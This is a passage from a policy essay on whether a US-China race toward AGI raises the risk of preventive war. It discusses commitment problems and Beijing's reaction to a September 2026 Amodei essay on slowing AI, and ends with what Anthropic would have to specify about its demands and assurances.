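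In this analysis, the greater danger comes from a country that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one, whereas supporters of AI superiority worry mostly about what a frightened China might do. If the democracy in the 18-month example built AGI first, it would have a year and a half to decide whether to let its rival follow. Its leaders would know that the choice would be harder once the rival had AGI too.

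Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the later version in *Import AI 430*. The risk of an attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Pressure to attack is strongest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, countries that are behind will feel they have time to catch up.

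Amodei's essays encourage much the same beliefs. Clark recognised the difficulty and described people who work on AI policy as trapped, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make governments more willing to attack. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. That is sensible advice about exaggeration, but someone who sincerely expects the technology to be decisive would find it hard to follow. Keeping quiet would also leave their own government unprepared.

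Delaney is more worried. He argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Part of the disagreement is about the kind of attack. Mueller argues that a war between great powers is the easiest kind to deter because everyone can see how much damage it would do, while leaders may think a cyberattack or a killing by agents is safer and easier to hide. Delaney's earlier estimate of a 60% chance of Chinese sabotage if China expected to lose its power is therefore compatible with a low probability of open war, although a small attack can grow into a large one.

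China may also prefer not to interfere. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and try to make better use of it. In that case, an attack would disrupt the research China hoped to copy. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

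In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing down would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a fast and open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security. Amodei's proposal to slow down fits Brundage's argument better, but if Kreps is right, it could prolong the most dangerous period unless governments also learned more about each other's projects.

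All these judgements rest on theory and analogies with other technologies, since no state has yet had to decide whether to fight over AGI. They are grounds for taking the risk of war seriously, but not for treating war as likely.

### How Beijing read the September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

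Asked about the essay at a press conference on the Monday, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The *Global Times* had already called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" in an editorial. KPBS also quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", but the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation.

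The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, whom Sputnik quotes from the *Global Times*, found it contradictory that Amodei wanted China to help slow AI down while also trying to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. His objection resembles the clash of assurances. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser agreed that Amodei's language leaves little room for engagement with China.

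China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Someone with that worry would pay particular attention to Amodei's earlier remarks about weakening autocracies from the inside.

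Chinese officials had formed these suspicions about the controls well before Amodei's September essay, largely because of what the American government was doing. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) reports that in May 2025, after Washington warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to "contain and suppress China". It adds that an institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security was already writing about American "AI containment". Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) quotes another commerce ministry remark, that "tripping others won't make you run faster".

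Public statements are imperfect evidence of what Chinese leaders think, because calling a foreign rule "containment" also helps to win sympathy abroad and justify spending on Chinese chips. Despite the angry response, Xi visited Washington later that month and agreed to an AI dialogue, which weakens the claim that hostile language makes cooperation impossible, though the dialogue has so far required little of China. None of the statements quoted here contained a threat of force, so they do not show that Beijing is considering preventive war, although a government planning one would be unlikely to announce it.

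### The case for a broad lead and vague threats

Amodei and Anthropic could reply that an AI lead is insurance. A government in 2026 cannot know whether it will face a blockade, a stolen model or a serious Chinese offer to negotiate, but more computing power and better models would help it respond to any of these. This is a good reason to maintain a general lead, though the government still has to buy the ships, drones or inspection equipment that a particular use requires.

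Vagueness can also help a government deter. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to an exact red line, whereas a less precise threat might keep the opponent further away. American ambiguity about defending Taiwan is also meant to discourage Taiwanese leaders from declaring independence. A government that has not published its demands can settle for less without seeming to fail, and the other side can make a concession without appearing to obey.

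But these arguments support being vague only about how the United States would respond to an attack or a refusal, not about what China must do to stay safe. A Chinese leader may be more cautious if he does not know how Washington would respond to a blockade, but he has less reason to keep the peace if he does not know whether doing so would protect his government. An open-ended list of demands is also likely to make Goliath's Curse worse, because he will have to guess what Washington will demand next.

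Finally, falling behind also carries a risk of war. If the roles in the commitment example were reversed, with China ahead in AI and the United States expecting its share to fall from 50 to 10, the United States would have the motive to act early. A Chinese lead in targeting might also tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan. Fearon warns of this but doubts that either country would gain enough from reaching AGI first to justify extreme measures, because both would still have nuclear weapons.

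If leads in AI will grow, as Amodei expects, it is reasonable to doubt that rough equality would last and to prefer an American lead. But those who prefer one still have to explain how the United States would keep China from acting on the fear that the lead creates.

### What Amodei and Anthropic would have to specify

An author who expects a lead to deter an attack on Taiwan should say whether this means an invasion or a blockade, which forces AI would improve, and when those forces would be ready. The author should also say what assurances China would have if it did not attack. An author who expects a lead to win a concession should state the demand, the deadline, what the United States would threaten or offer, and when the pressure would stop. A proposal to restrict China's AI should say whether it aims to delay AGI or prevent it, how long the policy would last, and whether it includes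 sabotage or air strikes. Amodei does not call for strikes, and he could easily add an explicit assurance against them.

Advocates of AI superiority would also have to say which aim takes priority when two conflict. For example, they could say whether the United States should sell China better chips in return for inspections, even though the sale would shrink the US lead.

Anthropic cannot make promises for the US government, but it can recommend them. It could propose, for instance, that the United States withhold its newest chips from China until inspectors can verify a common limit on training, and then relax the controls in stages. Washington would also promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces or to overthrow its government, and would say separately that it would help Taiwan resist an attack. Beijing might reject these terms or doubt that a later president would honour them,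 but it would know what the United States wanted and what China would get in return.
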